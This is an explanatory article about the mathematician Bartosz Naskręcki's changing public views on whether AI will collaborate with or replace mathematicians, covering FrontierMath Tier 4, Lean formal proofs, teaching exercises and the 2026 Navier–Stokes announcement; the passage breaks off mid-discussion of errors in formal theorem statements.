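# Bartosz Naskręcki in the Polish media on AI and the future of mathematicians

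## Who Naskręcki is and what he told the press in summer 2025

Bartosz Naskręcki is a Polish number theorist at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, where he is also a vice-dean in the mathematics and computer science faculty. In 2025 he wrote one of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI models. Since then, Polish journalists have often asked him about AI in mathematics, mostly for the Polish Press Agency (PAP), whose science service Nauka w Polsce also publishes in English as Science in Poland.

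Most of what Naskręcki has told the press bears on whether AI will be a collaborator or a replacement for mathematicians. A collaborator here means an AI that contributes to mathematics whose questions and direction come from people. A replacement would choose the problems, prove the results and check them without mathematicians. Naskręcki's assessment changed as the AI results came in, so the date of each statement matters.

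He works in number theory and algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. According to his speaker biography in AI Safety Poland's *Mathematical discovery in the age of AI* (2026), he won the Polish Mathematical Society's young mathematician award in 2013, took his doctorate in 2014 and then held research posts in Bayreuth, Bristol and Warsaw, among other places. He teaches cryptography, mathematical computing in Python and the use of language models in mathematics, and gives popular accounts of Poland's part in breaking the Enigma cipher. Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem* (2026) also lists him as a researcher at the Centre for Credible AI in Warsaw.

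Naskręcki works with these systems as well as commenting on them. His research description for students, *Eksperymentalne wsparcie tworzenia nowej matematyki z wykorzystaniem metod generatywnych i uczenia maszynowego*, proposes building small and medium-sized language models that solve mathematical problems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* reports that Epoch AI contracted him in 2025 to try out xAI's model Grok 4 and give his impressions. When he talks about FrontierMath, he is talking about a project he helped make for the same organisation.

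### FrontierMath and Tier 4

FrontierMath began in November 2024, when the leading models scored so well on older mathematics tests that the results no longer separated them. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, according to the technology writer henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. The original 300 problems came in three tiers, from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory problems that an early doctoral student might meet. At first, the best models solved fewer than 2 percent. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, came later. By April 2025 one of these, OpenAI's o4-mini, could solve around 20 percent of the problems across the three tiers, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*.

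Epoch AI therefore added a fourth tier of 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them. Each author spent some weeks on a piece of research in their own field, then turned the result into a single question whose answer a computer could check. Contributors signed a nondisclosure agreement and wrote to each other only through the messaging app Signal, in case ordinary e-mail ended up in a model's training data. Authors earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini failed to solve. In May 2025 Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend to finish the last batch. Scientific American reports that ten problems came out of those two days, though Polish coverage gives the impression that all 50 did.

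The answers should be large numbers because models are graded only on their final answers, and a model could guess "yes" or 3 by luck. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the scoring. A model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). It then submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. One of the public problems in the lower tiers had, as first worded, the answer 281718171540. Someone picking twelve-digit numbers at random would hit it about once in 900 billion tries.

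A large answer prevents lucky guesses, but a model can still work out small cases, spot a pattern and assume it continues. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, AI systems had solved three of the problems, and henry notes that those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but insufficiently justified. A Tier 4 score therefore measures whether a model reaches right answers to research-level questions, which is a slightly weaker test than requiring proofs.

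In August 2025 PAP reported that AI systems had solved four of the 50 problems. By that autumn they had solved nine, and the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, had reached 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A year later the test could no longer distinguish strong models. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in a run that began on 30 August 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100 percent in one that began on 29 September. Both figures come from Epoch AI's data file, reproduced in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

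The early and late scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Since 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, the low scores of 2025 may have somewhat understated the models' ability. For one problem, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that its own grading software was at fault, and several models gained credit for answers they had already given.

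OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once, and five of those eight were among the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. OpenAI's access would be a serious worry if its models did well only on the 28 problems it had seen.

### Lean, and what a machine can check

FrontierMath checks an answer. To check an argument, mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Rewriting a theorem and its proof in such a language is called formalisation. In lecture slides from 2025, Naskręcki (2025), in *Reasoning with AI*, illustrated the idea of a formal proof with a very small theorem of logic: if p is true, then p is still true when q is true as well. In Lean it looks like this:

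```
theorem keep (p q : Prop) : p → q → p :=
  fun hp _ => hp
```

Everything before the `:=` is the statement, which declares that p and q are propositions and asserts "if p, then, if q, then p". Everything after the `:=` is the proof, a recipe for turning evidence for p and evidence for q into evidence for p. The recipe names the first piece of evidence `hp`, ignores the second and returns `hp`. Lean checks that the recipe proves the statement. It would check a million-line proof the same way, and no person would need to read the lines.

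Somebody does need to read the statement. Suppose the author meant to write the theorem above but typed q at the end instead of p. The new statement is also true and has an equally short proof, so Lean would accept it, even though it isn't the theorem the author intended. The risk is larger with a famous conjecture, because its statement depends on many definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes what the proof establishes.

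This division of labour bears on whether AI will be a collaborator for mathematicians or a replacement. Lean takes over the tedious part of refereeing, but as long as people care about the answer, they will still decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended and whether it was worth proving.

### The calculator remark

On 29 July 2025 the website Research in Poland (2025) published an article, credited to Adam Mickiewicz University, about Naskręcki's part in FrontierMath. It twice likens AI to an advanced calculator, a description that later coverage held against him. The university wrote that Naskręcki "proved that AI is still just more advanced calculator". It quoted him as saying that the result "shows that AI is still like a very advanced calculator", one that does complex calculations but "does not understand deep mathematics".

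The comparison is Naskręcki's, but the words "proved" and "just" are the university's, as is the opening claim that human expertise in mathematics remains irreplaceable. The article does quote him saying something similar, that the project is proof that Polish mathematicians' skills "cannot be replaced by machines". Both quotations come from a university advertising its AI centre, so they deserve less weight than an interview. Taken at face value, they show that in July 2025 he firmly viewed AI as a tool rather than a collaborator.

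The evidence in the article was weaker than it looked. The university wrote that the best model, o4-mini, solved 6.3 percent of FrontierMath's 350 problems. That figure is almost certainly for Tier 4 alone. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* recorded o4-mini's Tier 4 score on launch day as 6.25 percent, or three of the 48 private problems. The same model solved about one in five of the other 300 problems. The article also cited the mathematician Terence Tao as expecting that AI would fail to solve "these problems" for many years, but henry connects Tao's forecast with the original three tiers and says he suggested several years for the hardest of them.

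Others left the Berkeley meeting with a very different impression. Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped lead it, gave o4-mini what he considered a good doctoral-level open question, and the model produced a correct solution in about ten minutes. He likened the experience to working with a "strong collaborator" and told Scientific American that dismissing such systems as just a computer was a grave mistake. Ono was a consultant to Epoch AI, which gave him a reason to find the exercise impressive. Even so, the solution is hard to reconcile with the view that the model is like a calculator.

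Naskręcki's slides from the same year are also hard to reconcile with the calculator line. He compared the new reasoning models to an assistant with very specialised qualifications and expected one of them to fully prove a serious mathematical hypothesis by 2028. He also forecast models that would form hypotheses independently and settle them formally, which would go much of the way toward replacing mathematicians. The slides seem a better guide to what he thought than the calculator line, which reads like a phrase for a press release.

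### The August interview

PAP journalist Ludwika Tomala interviewed him the following month. Science in Poland published the English version as *Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test that no human could pass*. Polskie Radio's 21 August summary, *Polish mathematician helps craft ultra-hard exam to test AI’s limits* (2025), adds several points from the same PAP material.

He first described his own problem, for which Epoch AI had asked for something entirely new, with no solution anywhere online. According to Polskie Radio, he put 15 years of research into it. The solution takes up 13 dense pages. He called it "my buried scientific work" because the result had to stay secret and he could not publish it. (GPT-5.4 solved the problem in March 2026, in one of eleven attempts, according to NDTV.) He thought a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month just to find an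 approach to a problem of this kind, and he doubted anyone alive could solve all 50.

He then predicted that AI would answer most of the 50 problems correctly within two to three years, and that people could then speak of "a model that is a truly good mathematician". Polskie Radio softened this to a system one could reasonably call a capable mathematical reasoner, but the stronger wording is the one in quotation marks. Progress was faster than he predicted. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, thirteen months after the interview, once AI had solved every remaining problem at least once. AI had therefore met his standard for a truly good mathematician by then at the latest.

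He thought such a model would still leave mathematicians with work to do. He told PAP that AI is brilliant at combining existing knowledge but "cannot create new concepts". For example, he said no current model would work out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. If models came to solve every problem that people could set them, he said, the "last domain" left to mathematicians would be thinking up new and crazy ideas.

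His view of careers follows from this. Much published mathematics extends a known theory slightly, to one more case or under one weaker assumption. Naskręcki called this cutting coupons, a Polish idiom for living off earlier success, and said there would be no more of it. His implicit reasoning is that if a model can recombine known results quickly and cheaply, a paper that does only that is no longer worth a year of a researcher's time. He wrote more bluntly in his slides that searching for patterns is easy and that the idea is what counts. According to Polskie Radio, he thought a scientific career still made sense if it moved towards fundamental questions and non-obvious solutions. He doesn't explain in either account how a beginner learns to ask fundamental questions without first practising on small ones, which is probably the more pressing problem for a doctoral student.

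Naskręcki said that new ideas would come from living. People take walks, read books and go to plays, and connections between such remote things "give birth to ideas that AI has no access to". He concluded that people would be valued most for asking questions and having original ideas, and no longer for carrying out routine tasks correctly.

He applied the same reasoning to work and schooling in general, calling AI "a hammer that hits us over the head" and saying it would force people to rethink both. He wanted to abandon what he called the Prussian model of school, which he said trained obedient soldiers, and to bring up people who think independently, take risks and build new things. According to Polskie Radio, he also wanted schools to put first two abilities that he thought machines still lacked: fluid intelligence, meaning the creative solving of unfamiliar problems, and slow, deliberate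 thinking. The second was an odd choice even in August 2025, because reasoning models already worked slowly through many steps before answering, and o4-mini had solved Ono's problem that way three months earlier.

All this describes AI as a collaborator that carries out the work while people ask the questions and supply the imagination. This division of labor lasts only as long as the claim about new concepts holds.

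### What would count against the advantage he claimed

Naskręcki chose the Riemann hypothesis as an example of what AI cannot do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found working with the company's model Claude. Naskręcki's statement is still literally true, because he was speaking of the models of August 2025, but his example held for fifteen months. He commented in Nauka w Polsce's *Badacz o dowodzie na hipotezę Riemanna* (2026) that AI models would increasingly be at least co-participants in discoveries. Alpöge's part in the proof leaves some room for Naskręcki's original claim, but how much depends on which of the decisive ideas were Alpöge's and which were Claude's.

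FrontierMath scores are very weak evidence of whether a model can introduce new concepts, because people have already posed and solved every Tier 4 problem. A model could score 100 percent without introducing a concept, or have many original concepts and still fail on the arithmetic.

A fair test has to define in advance what counts as a new concept. Otherwise, a defender of Naskręcki's view can dismiss any success afterwards as recombination. His slides help because he named two things that models could not yet do: combine two completely separate areas of mathematics, and find a meaningful generalisation. Either would count against his view if a model did it without a human hint and specialists then used the result in their own work. It would count even more heavily if a model proposed a definition or conjecture that other mathematicians took up, because he reserved asking questions for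 people.

Some evidence of this kind now exists. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), by July 2026 AI had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics, for instance on the unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. OpenAI released a broad range of new results from an internal model, with Lean formalisations, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026). If specialists found in one of those proofs a new construction that no person had suggested to the model, it would come close to a direct counterexample to the claim that AI "cannot create new concepts".

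However, companies choose which successes to announce, and nobody outside sees the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to correct for this by giving five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. Each system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, so autonomous success on open problems was still rare in late summer 2026, at least at that price. But Naskręcki described an inability rather than low reliability, and solving even two open problems fits poorly with the comparison to a calculator. The test didn't measure whether AI can pose questions, since people had posed all 68 problems.

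His explanation for the advantage, that it comes from walks, books and plays, is the hardest part to test. Models are trained on many books and plays, so they have some access to any useful connections found there. Models do not take walks, but having an idea on a walk does not show that the walk caused it. The claim would gain support if specialists judged ideas without knowing whether they came from people or models, and the ones they considered original kept coming from people and hardly ever from models. If the specialists could not tell the two apart, mathematicians could no longer cite their walks as the reason AI needs them.

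## An AI solves his own problem, and his advice on teaching

Later in 2025, Naskręcki wrote a commentary for *Nature Physics* with Ken Ono, who had described AI as a strong collaborator after the Berkeley meeting. Judging by the summary in Adam Mickiewicz University's *Mathematical discoveries in the age of artificial intelligence*, the commentary is closer to Ono's view than to the calculator comparison. It covers the automation of proofs and the ways AI supports researchers' creativity. Naskręcki and Ono also ask academic mathematicians to help shape the responsible use of AI in science.

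The university's summary mentions only "challenges and opportunities". Naskręcki was blunter about the risks in the abstract for a lecture with almost the same title, where he promised to discuss whether AI was close to surpassing mathematicians and whether "the end of scientific institutions is upon us". He also wrote that models do very well at some kinds of reasoning and "still fail completely in others". AI Safety Poland printed this abstract for a talk in May 2026, but he had already used it word for word for a lecture on 4 February. It therefore reflects his views before March 2026, when a model solved his own problem.

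In September 2026 Naskręcki told PAP that a year earlier he had bet colleagues that the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, would be solved around July 2026 (Nauka w Polsce, *Dr Naskręcki*, 2026).

### GPT-5.4 and the Tier 4 problem

Naskręcki had designed his FrontierMath problem to be hard for AI. According to Garry's List, an openly pro-technology site, it draws on algebraic geometry, arithmetic and Galois theory, which studies the symmetries among an equation's solutions. He had proved the underlying result about eight years earlier in a paper he never published. Before submitting the problem, he "spiced it up", added deliberate stumbling blocks and tested it on a version of o4-mini to make sure the model failed.

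NDTV reported that the problem took nearly 20 years to design, while the figure given in August 2025 was 15 years of research. Both figures refer to the time he spent learning the mathematics behind his 13-page solution, not the time he spent writing the question.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved it in March 2026. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI tested the model on Tier 4, then ran it ten more times to see how many problems it would solve at least once. One of those extra runs produced the right answer to Naskręcki's problem, which no model had solved before. Garry's List adds that Epoch AI had withheld the problem from OpenAI, so the company could not have trained the model on its solution.

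In the successful run, the AI found a pattern linking the arithmetic of the problem to its geometry. It then used what Naskręcki called "one very nice summation trick" to avoid the most advanced machinery. Naskręcki read the solution and called it good mathematics, nicely written. "This isn't a bad hack," he said, although Garry's List describes the step as extrapolation, which might suggest a lucky guess from a pattern. He is about as well placed to judge as anyone, but other mathematicians can't check his verdict while the problem stays secret.

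GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version, solved a different Tier 4 problem in a less impressive way. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, the model found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Such a shortcut was less likely with Naskręcki's result, since he had never published it.

### His reaction

He responded on X on 5 March, in English, so the wording is his own. "It finally happened-my personal move 37 or more," he wrote. Move 37 refers to a game of Go that the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move was so unlike what a strong human player would choose that professionals studied it and learned from it.

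The comparison fits his surprise better than it fits the mathematics. Go players could all see move 37 and use the idea in their own games, but nobody outside the project can learn from how the model solved Naskręcki's problem. He already knew the answer and was impressed instead by the quality of the work, which he described as clean and "almost human".

Naskręcki's view of AI did change, but Garry's List overstates the change when it says he reversed his position completely. Both Garry's List and NDTV told the story as a sceptic's conversion, contrasting the post with the calculator remark of the previous summer. His university had quoted him as saying that AI did not understand deep mathematics, and now he said he had "a tool that understands my idea on par with the top experts". But he also wrote that he had felt this coming for weeks while testing new models, and his 2025 slides had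 forecast much more than one solved problem.

He still put himself in charge, saying he enjoyed working with the models as equals while "being the leader of ideas". On the same day he gave GPT-5.4 another idea he had been developing, and it found a counterexample that would have taken him months to find. It was a collaborator in a fairly ordinary sense, like a colleague who points out that an idea is wrong before any more time goes into it.

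The March results did not contradict his earlier claim that AI cannot create new concepts. Epoch AI also tried GPT-5.4 Pro on a separate collection of problems that no mathematician has solved, and it solved none of them. The model made some novel observations about one, but the problem's author had anticipated observations of that form and considered them relatively uninteresting.

### What one success in eleven is worth

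Counting the first run, GPT-5.4 had eleven attempts at Naskręcki's problem and succeeded once. Suppose that its true success rate is 1 in 11. Each attempt then fails with probability 10/11, and the chance that eleven independent attempts contain at least one success is

1 − (10/11)^11 ≈ 0.65

or about 65 percent. Twenty-five attempts would bring it to just over 90 percent.

A model that is wrong ten times out of eleven can therefore be very useful if someone can tell with little effort which attempt is right. This is easy on FrontierMath because Epoch AI has the answer on file. A mathematician working on an open problem would have eleven conflicting arguments and no answer key. Choosing the most common answer would not help, because the correct one appeared only once. If a specialist needed a week to referee each argument, finding a correct one would take eleven weeks of reading on average,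 and many specialists would rather work on the problem themselves.

If the model has to write its proofs in Lean, a computer rejects the failed attempts, and a person has to read the formal statement only once because it is the same for every attempt. A low success rate therefore matters much less in mathematics than in fields where each check needs a laboratory or a panel of experts.

However, one success in eleven attempts gives only a very rough estimate of the success rate. The standard exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 percent to 41 percent. If the rate were 0.2 percent, the March solution was a fluke that eleven attempts would produce about one time in forty. Eleven attempts would almost never all fail if the rate were 41 percent.

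There is also a selection effect, and it flatters the model. People discuss the 1 in 11 because this is the problem that GPT-5.4 happened to solve. By Epoch AI's count, models had now solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems at least once. That includes Naskręcki's, so 29 were still unsolved before the ten extra runs. Ten attempts at each make 290 attempts, which yielded one new solution. Anyone guessing beforehand how often GPT-5.4 would crack a given unsolved problem would have done better with 1 in 300 than with 1 in 11. (Some of the other 28 may have been impossible to get right, given the errors that Epoch AI corrected in June.)

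Garry's List reproduces a longer post about the eleven runs, in which Naskręcki wrote that the model tried a slightly different tactic each time and reached the critical conclusion only once. He took this to show "how fragile the reasoning of LLMs still is", and he thought a huge pool of questions remained out of reach. Garry's List presents the document he released with the post as a formal analysis, but he called it a semi-automatic summary and a very basic overview.

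He also said that, in his experience, such "early birds" indicate a radical change in quality in the next models. One success in eleven is weak statistical support for that prediction, but he had also been testing models for months. He was right, and GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of the corrected Tier 4 less than six months later.

### The Warsaw lecture

On 8 June 2026 Naskręcki gave a 35-minute lecture in Warsaw about using AI for work that requires thinking. In *Will AI replace our minds?* (Naskręcki, 2026), he asked the audience what they most often used AI for and offered three answers: explaining a topic that is still unclear, doing a task such as writing code or solving a problem, or checking their work, for instance by finding the first error in it. He added that most people do all three and needn't feel guilty about any of them.

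Naskręcki thought the important question was who stays in control. AI can produce a finished result, but the person who uses it is still responsible for understanding that result, verifying it and choosing what to do. He was happy for people to delegate calculations, drafts and tests. To judge whether they had used AI well, he suggested they ask themselves afterwards, "do I understand more, and can I explain it?"

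He answered the question in his title with advice, "Do not hand over responsibility," which would be sensible whether AI overtook mathematicians next year or never.

One slide does bear on the prediction. In August 2025 he had said that AI could not create new concepts. In June he said that it could combine known techniques and analogies into new proposals and search quickly through examples and counterexamples, but that it could not reliably judge whether a proposal was "genuinely new, important, and correct".

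This is a big retreat. If AI can create concepts but can't judge them, mathematics no longer needs people to supply concepts, only to judge them, and even that job is shrinking. Lean can check whether a proof is correct. Models can help check whether an idea is new, as GPT-5.4 Pro did when it found a preprint that a specialist had missed. That leaves judging importance, which depends at least partly on what mathematicians care about and is probably the part that people will keep longest.

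### The exercises

Most of the lecture consisted of small problems in which a plausible answer turns out to be wrong. One is to count the rectangles in a grid with m rows and k columns of cells. Two horizontal lines and two vertical lines determine a rectangle, and the grid has m + 1 horizontal lines and k + 1 vertical lines, so the number of rectangles is C(m+1, 2) × C(k+1, 2), where C(n, 2) is the number of ways to choose two things from n. The tempting answer, m × k, counts only the single cells. A chessboard has 64 cells and 36 × 36 = 1,296 rectangles.

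Naskręcki uses this problem twice. In the first case, an AI agent writes a program to count the rectangles and makes a typical mistake, leaving out one of the vertical lines. He tells it to test very small grids first, and a one-cell grid exposes the error. A rectangle needs two vertical lines, but the program has only one to choose from, so it finds no rectangles instead of one.

Then he turned the AI into a tutor. When a student answers 64 for the chessboard, the AI only asks how many vertical lines bound eight columns. The student says nine and works out the rest after one more question. The AI then gives the student a 2 × 3 grid to solve alone (the answer is 18). Naskręcki counted the session as a success only if the student could solve the new case and explain the method without looking at the conversation.

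Another exercise concerns the formula n² + n + 41, which gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where it gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. The forty primes before that would convince most people that the pattern always holds. A computer finds the failure immediately, but it takes a little algebra to see that it was bound to happen, because n² + n + c equals c² whenever n = c − 1.

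The number 341 is a similar example of how passing a check establishes only what the check tests. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1, and programs use this as a quick test for primes. The number 341 passes, even though it is 11 × 31. Dividing 2^10, or 1,024, by 341 leaves a remainder of 1, so dividing 2^340, which is a power of 2^10, does too.

### What this would mean for university courses

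His rules for using AI are for schools. Students should begin with their own attempt, keep the draft, ask for a hint before a solution and say where AI helped. A university that took these rules seriously would have to change its homework first. A lecturer can no longer learn much from a finished homework solution, since the student may have asked a model to "do" the problem rather than "explain" it. By Naskręcki's criterion, the lecturer should set a fresh variant of the problem and have the student explain the method unaided. That requires supervised tests or short oral exams, which take a lot of staff time. Ten-minute oral exams for 150 students would take 25 hours.

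Marking the draft as well as the answer would take less work, but a student can ask a model for a convincing draft, including a point where the student seems to get stuck. Naskręcki's recommended prompt tells the AI to ask one diagnostic question, give one hint and wait, but an impatient student can override it with one more message. His methods suit people who want to learn but are less useful to a lecturer who has to grade everyone.

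Finding errors looks more promising as an exam task. Naskręcki showed the old "proof" that 1 = 2, which contains a hidden division by zero, and asked for the first invalid step and the condition it breaks. A lecturer could do the same with a flawed proof from an AI model. In a supervised exam, this would test the skill Naskręcki most wants students to keep.

Naskręcki can try such things in his own classes. *Courses* lists an introduction to neural networks among those he teaches in 2025/26. Much of his course material is in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with code that students can run. His lecture abstract also raises the "flipped classroom", in which students study the material at home and solve problems in class. That would help with the grading problem, because the lecturer would see students' first attempts.

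Marek Małolepszy of Lodz University of Technology reached similar conclusions for engineers. *Dr Małolepszy o nauczaniu matematyki na uczelniach technicznych* (Nauka w Polsce, 2026) reports that he interviewed 21 lecturers in basic engineering subjects about the mathematics their students need. The lecturers wanted students to understand concepts, know when to apply them and have basic skill in calculation, but did not expect them to remember every formula. Małolepszy warned against treating software as a black box that turns problems into results. His study records what lecturers want, so it can't show that teaching this way works, but it suggests that Naskręcki's priorities are not limited to pure mathematicians.

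The lecturers also described a difficulty that Naskręcki's exercises barely address. Engineering problems are rarely stated mathematically, and students struggle to recognise which mathematics applies to, for example, stress in a structure or heat flow. His exercises state the mathematical problem for them, with the grid drawn and the formula written down. He comes closest to having students find their own question when he asks why n² + n + 41 fails exactly where it does. Yet he wants people to keep the choice of direction for themselves, and students would need much more practice at choosing than these exercises give them.

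## His comments on the Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the one Naskręcki says he had bet on. He commented twice for PAP, first at the Economic Forum in Karpacz on 9 September and then in a longer interview with Ludwika Tomala, published on 13 September.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move:

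∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, and the second means that the fluid keeps its volume as it flows. The problem is whether a fluid that fills all of three-dimensional space, starts out moving smoothly and feels only smooth forces must keep moving smoothly for ever. OpenAI's agents proved that it need not by finding a vortex in which the speed becomes infinite after a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that this has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules, which the equations ignore.

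### The scale of the effort

Naskręcki told Nauka w Polsce that the solution took 10,000 agents more than 80 hours and cost 15 million dollars "for the training alone", on top of the infrastructure and years of investment worth many billions. He compared the effort to the Moon landing.

The first two figures agree with PAP's news report *Firma OpenAI ogłosiła, że rozwiązała jeden z matematycznych problemów milenijnych* (Nauka w Polsce, 2026), which gives about 10,000 agents and 88 hours, plus 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Other Polish reports differ slightly. *AI miało rozwiązać problem wart milion dolarów* (Petryszyn, 2026) mentions only "thousands" of bots. *Sensacja w świecie nauki* (Starużyk, 2026) calls the problem 90 years old, while Naskręcki said it was more than 100. The equations date from the 19th century, and Starużyk is presumably counting from Jean Leray's work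 on them in 1934.

The $15 million figure looks like a mix-up. OpenAI reported that its agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, and the programmer Simon Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. That covers running the agents but not training the model. About 130 billion of the tokens were used on Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at the same price. This fits the estimate of "several million dollars" that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine. Naskręcki may have heard Willison's figure, or a similar one, and misapplied it.

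The mistake matters a little, because comparing the proof to the Moon landing makes it sound like a feat nobody could repeat soon. The years of investment were on that scale, but OpenAI doesn't have to pay for them again with each theorem. In November, OpenAI announced that it had solved part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Matematyk* (2026).

### "A human working together with a machine"

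In Karpacz, Naskręcki called the result an "absolute breakthrough". He said mathematicians now had a tool that could solve the hardest problems they can imagine. He was ready to cross Navier–Stokes off the list of seven Millennium problems, which left five, since Grigori Perelman had already proved the Poincaré conjecture. Nauka w Polsce's *Karpacz/ Ekspert o rozwiązaniu problemu Naviera-Stokesa* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that this did not end the role of mathematicians. It quotes him as saying it was "quite the opposite", and that now was the moment for them to join in "very intensively". He said some fields were already speeding up and new ones were beginning to appear.

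He sounded more shaken in the interview. He described "terrible chaos" and said it was time for people to wake up and decide together what they wanted to do in this new world. He said humanity had suddenly gained a tool that "is catching up with us in thinking", the one thing people had believed made them unique in the universe. But he also called the solution a great achievement of the human intellect and "evidently a victory of a human working together with a machine".

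His claim about the hardest problems goes too far, although solving even one of them was astonishing. OpenAI had its model attempt all the open Millennium problems and a few others, but Navier–Stokes was the only Millennium problem whose solution it announced that September. More than half of the tokens were spent on the other attempts, including a related result on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity.

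His phrase about a human working with a machine needs explaining, because people contributed to this proof in two different ways. Mathematicians at OpenAI picked the problem and directed the agents, which worked for 88 hours and sent each other 2.7 million messages. The strategy came largely from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid, who had spent years building singular flows out of an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution, but together they produce a blowup. Combining the layers also made the outside force rough, while the Millennium problem requires a smooth one, and the agents found a way around this.

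Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did not use AI. Córdoba likes to joke, "I don't use AI: I have Luis." Naskręcki's phrase better describes Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had spent most of a year on closely related problems with help from several AI models. OpenAI's run was still a collaboration in the sense that people chose the question and supplied much of the approach. But the mathematicians had less to do once it started, and a larger share of their contribution came from earlier work.

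The proof may also be compatible with his August 2025 claim that AI cannot create new concepts. He said then that AI was brilliant at combining existing knowledge, and the proof could be a very hard example of that, since it extends a published method past its last obstacle. Specialists will have to judge how new that step was.

### The bet

Tomala asked him whether he had expected the breakthrough so soon. He replied that he had won his bet that it would come around July 2026.

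The Navier–Stokes problem was not solved in July. Brown University (2026) still described it as open on 26 August, in an article about its mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, who was using AI to search for singularities. OpenAI's agents finished on 5 September, five weeks after the end of July. Whether that counts as "around July" depends on what Naskręcki agreed with his colleagues. There seems to be no public record of the bet from 2025, so his memory is the only source for its terms, and people are more likely to mention the bets they win. Still, missing by about five weeks on a question that had been open for generations would be very good forecasting.

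The bet is surprising given his public statements at the time. If he made it in September 2025, it came less than two months after his university quoted him comparing AI to a very advanced calculator, and only weeks after he told PAP that AI would need two to three years to answer most of the Tier 4 problems. That would mean he expected a Millennium problem to be solved well before AI could pass a test of problems that people had already solved.

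These can be reconciled if he bet only that the problem would be solved. He did not tell PAP whether the bet specified who or what would solve it. In 2025 there were good reasons to expect people to solve it. Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had found a blowup of the Euler equations inside a cylinder in 2013, and by 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found one driven by a rough force. Someone who followed this work could have made the bet without expecting much of AI. Alternatively, Naskręcki may have privately expected more of AI than he told the press, which would fit his slides from that year. In either case, winning the bet is weaker evidence than it sounds that he foresaw what AI would do.

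### If the code compiles

OpenAI's paper is 160 pages long, and Tomala suggested that reviewers would need months to check it for hallucinations. Naskręcki disagreed. He said that language models had been able to write formal versions of their proofs for some months, and OpenAI had published one in Lean alongside the paper. If the code compiles, the proof has no gaps, so people only need to check that the "header" of the theorem is accurate.

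He contrasted this with traditional refereeing, in which a few mathematicians read the whole paper and sometimes miss mistakes. He said that formal proofs are much harder to write but take far less human work to check for correctness. He admitted that mathematicians had not yet worked out good practice for reviewing them.

The argument is mostly right, and it answers reports that treated the proof as unconfirmed. On the day of the announcement, Kowal (2026) wrote in *Jeden z największych problemów matematyki poległ z komputerem* that some experts doubted the proof itself. Petryszyn wrote that nothing was official until independent researchers had verified the proof. Lean had already checked the reasoning by then, more thoroughly than any referee could.

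But Naskręcki also said, wrongly, that Lean guarantees a statement "is formalised correctly". Lean checks only the proof, as he recognised a moment later when he asked people to check the header.

The header may not be enough either. It could state, in Lean's notation, that for some viscosity ν, some smooth starting velocity and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever. There could still be three mistakes.

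The first is that the author requires ν ≥ 0 instead of ν > 0. A fluid with no viscosity then qualifies, so a blowup of the Euler equations proves the theorem. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof for Euler by 22 August, and with this one wrong symbol their result could pass as a "solution" of the Millennium problem, though a careful reader of the header would catch the error.

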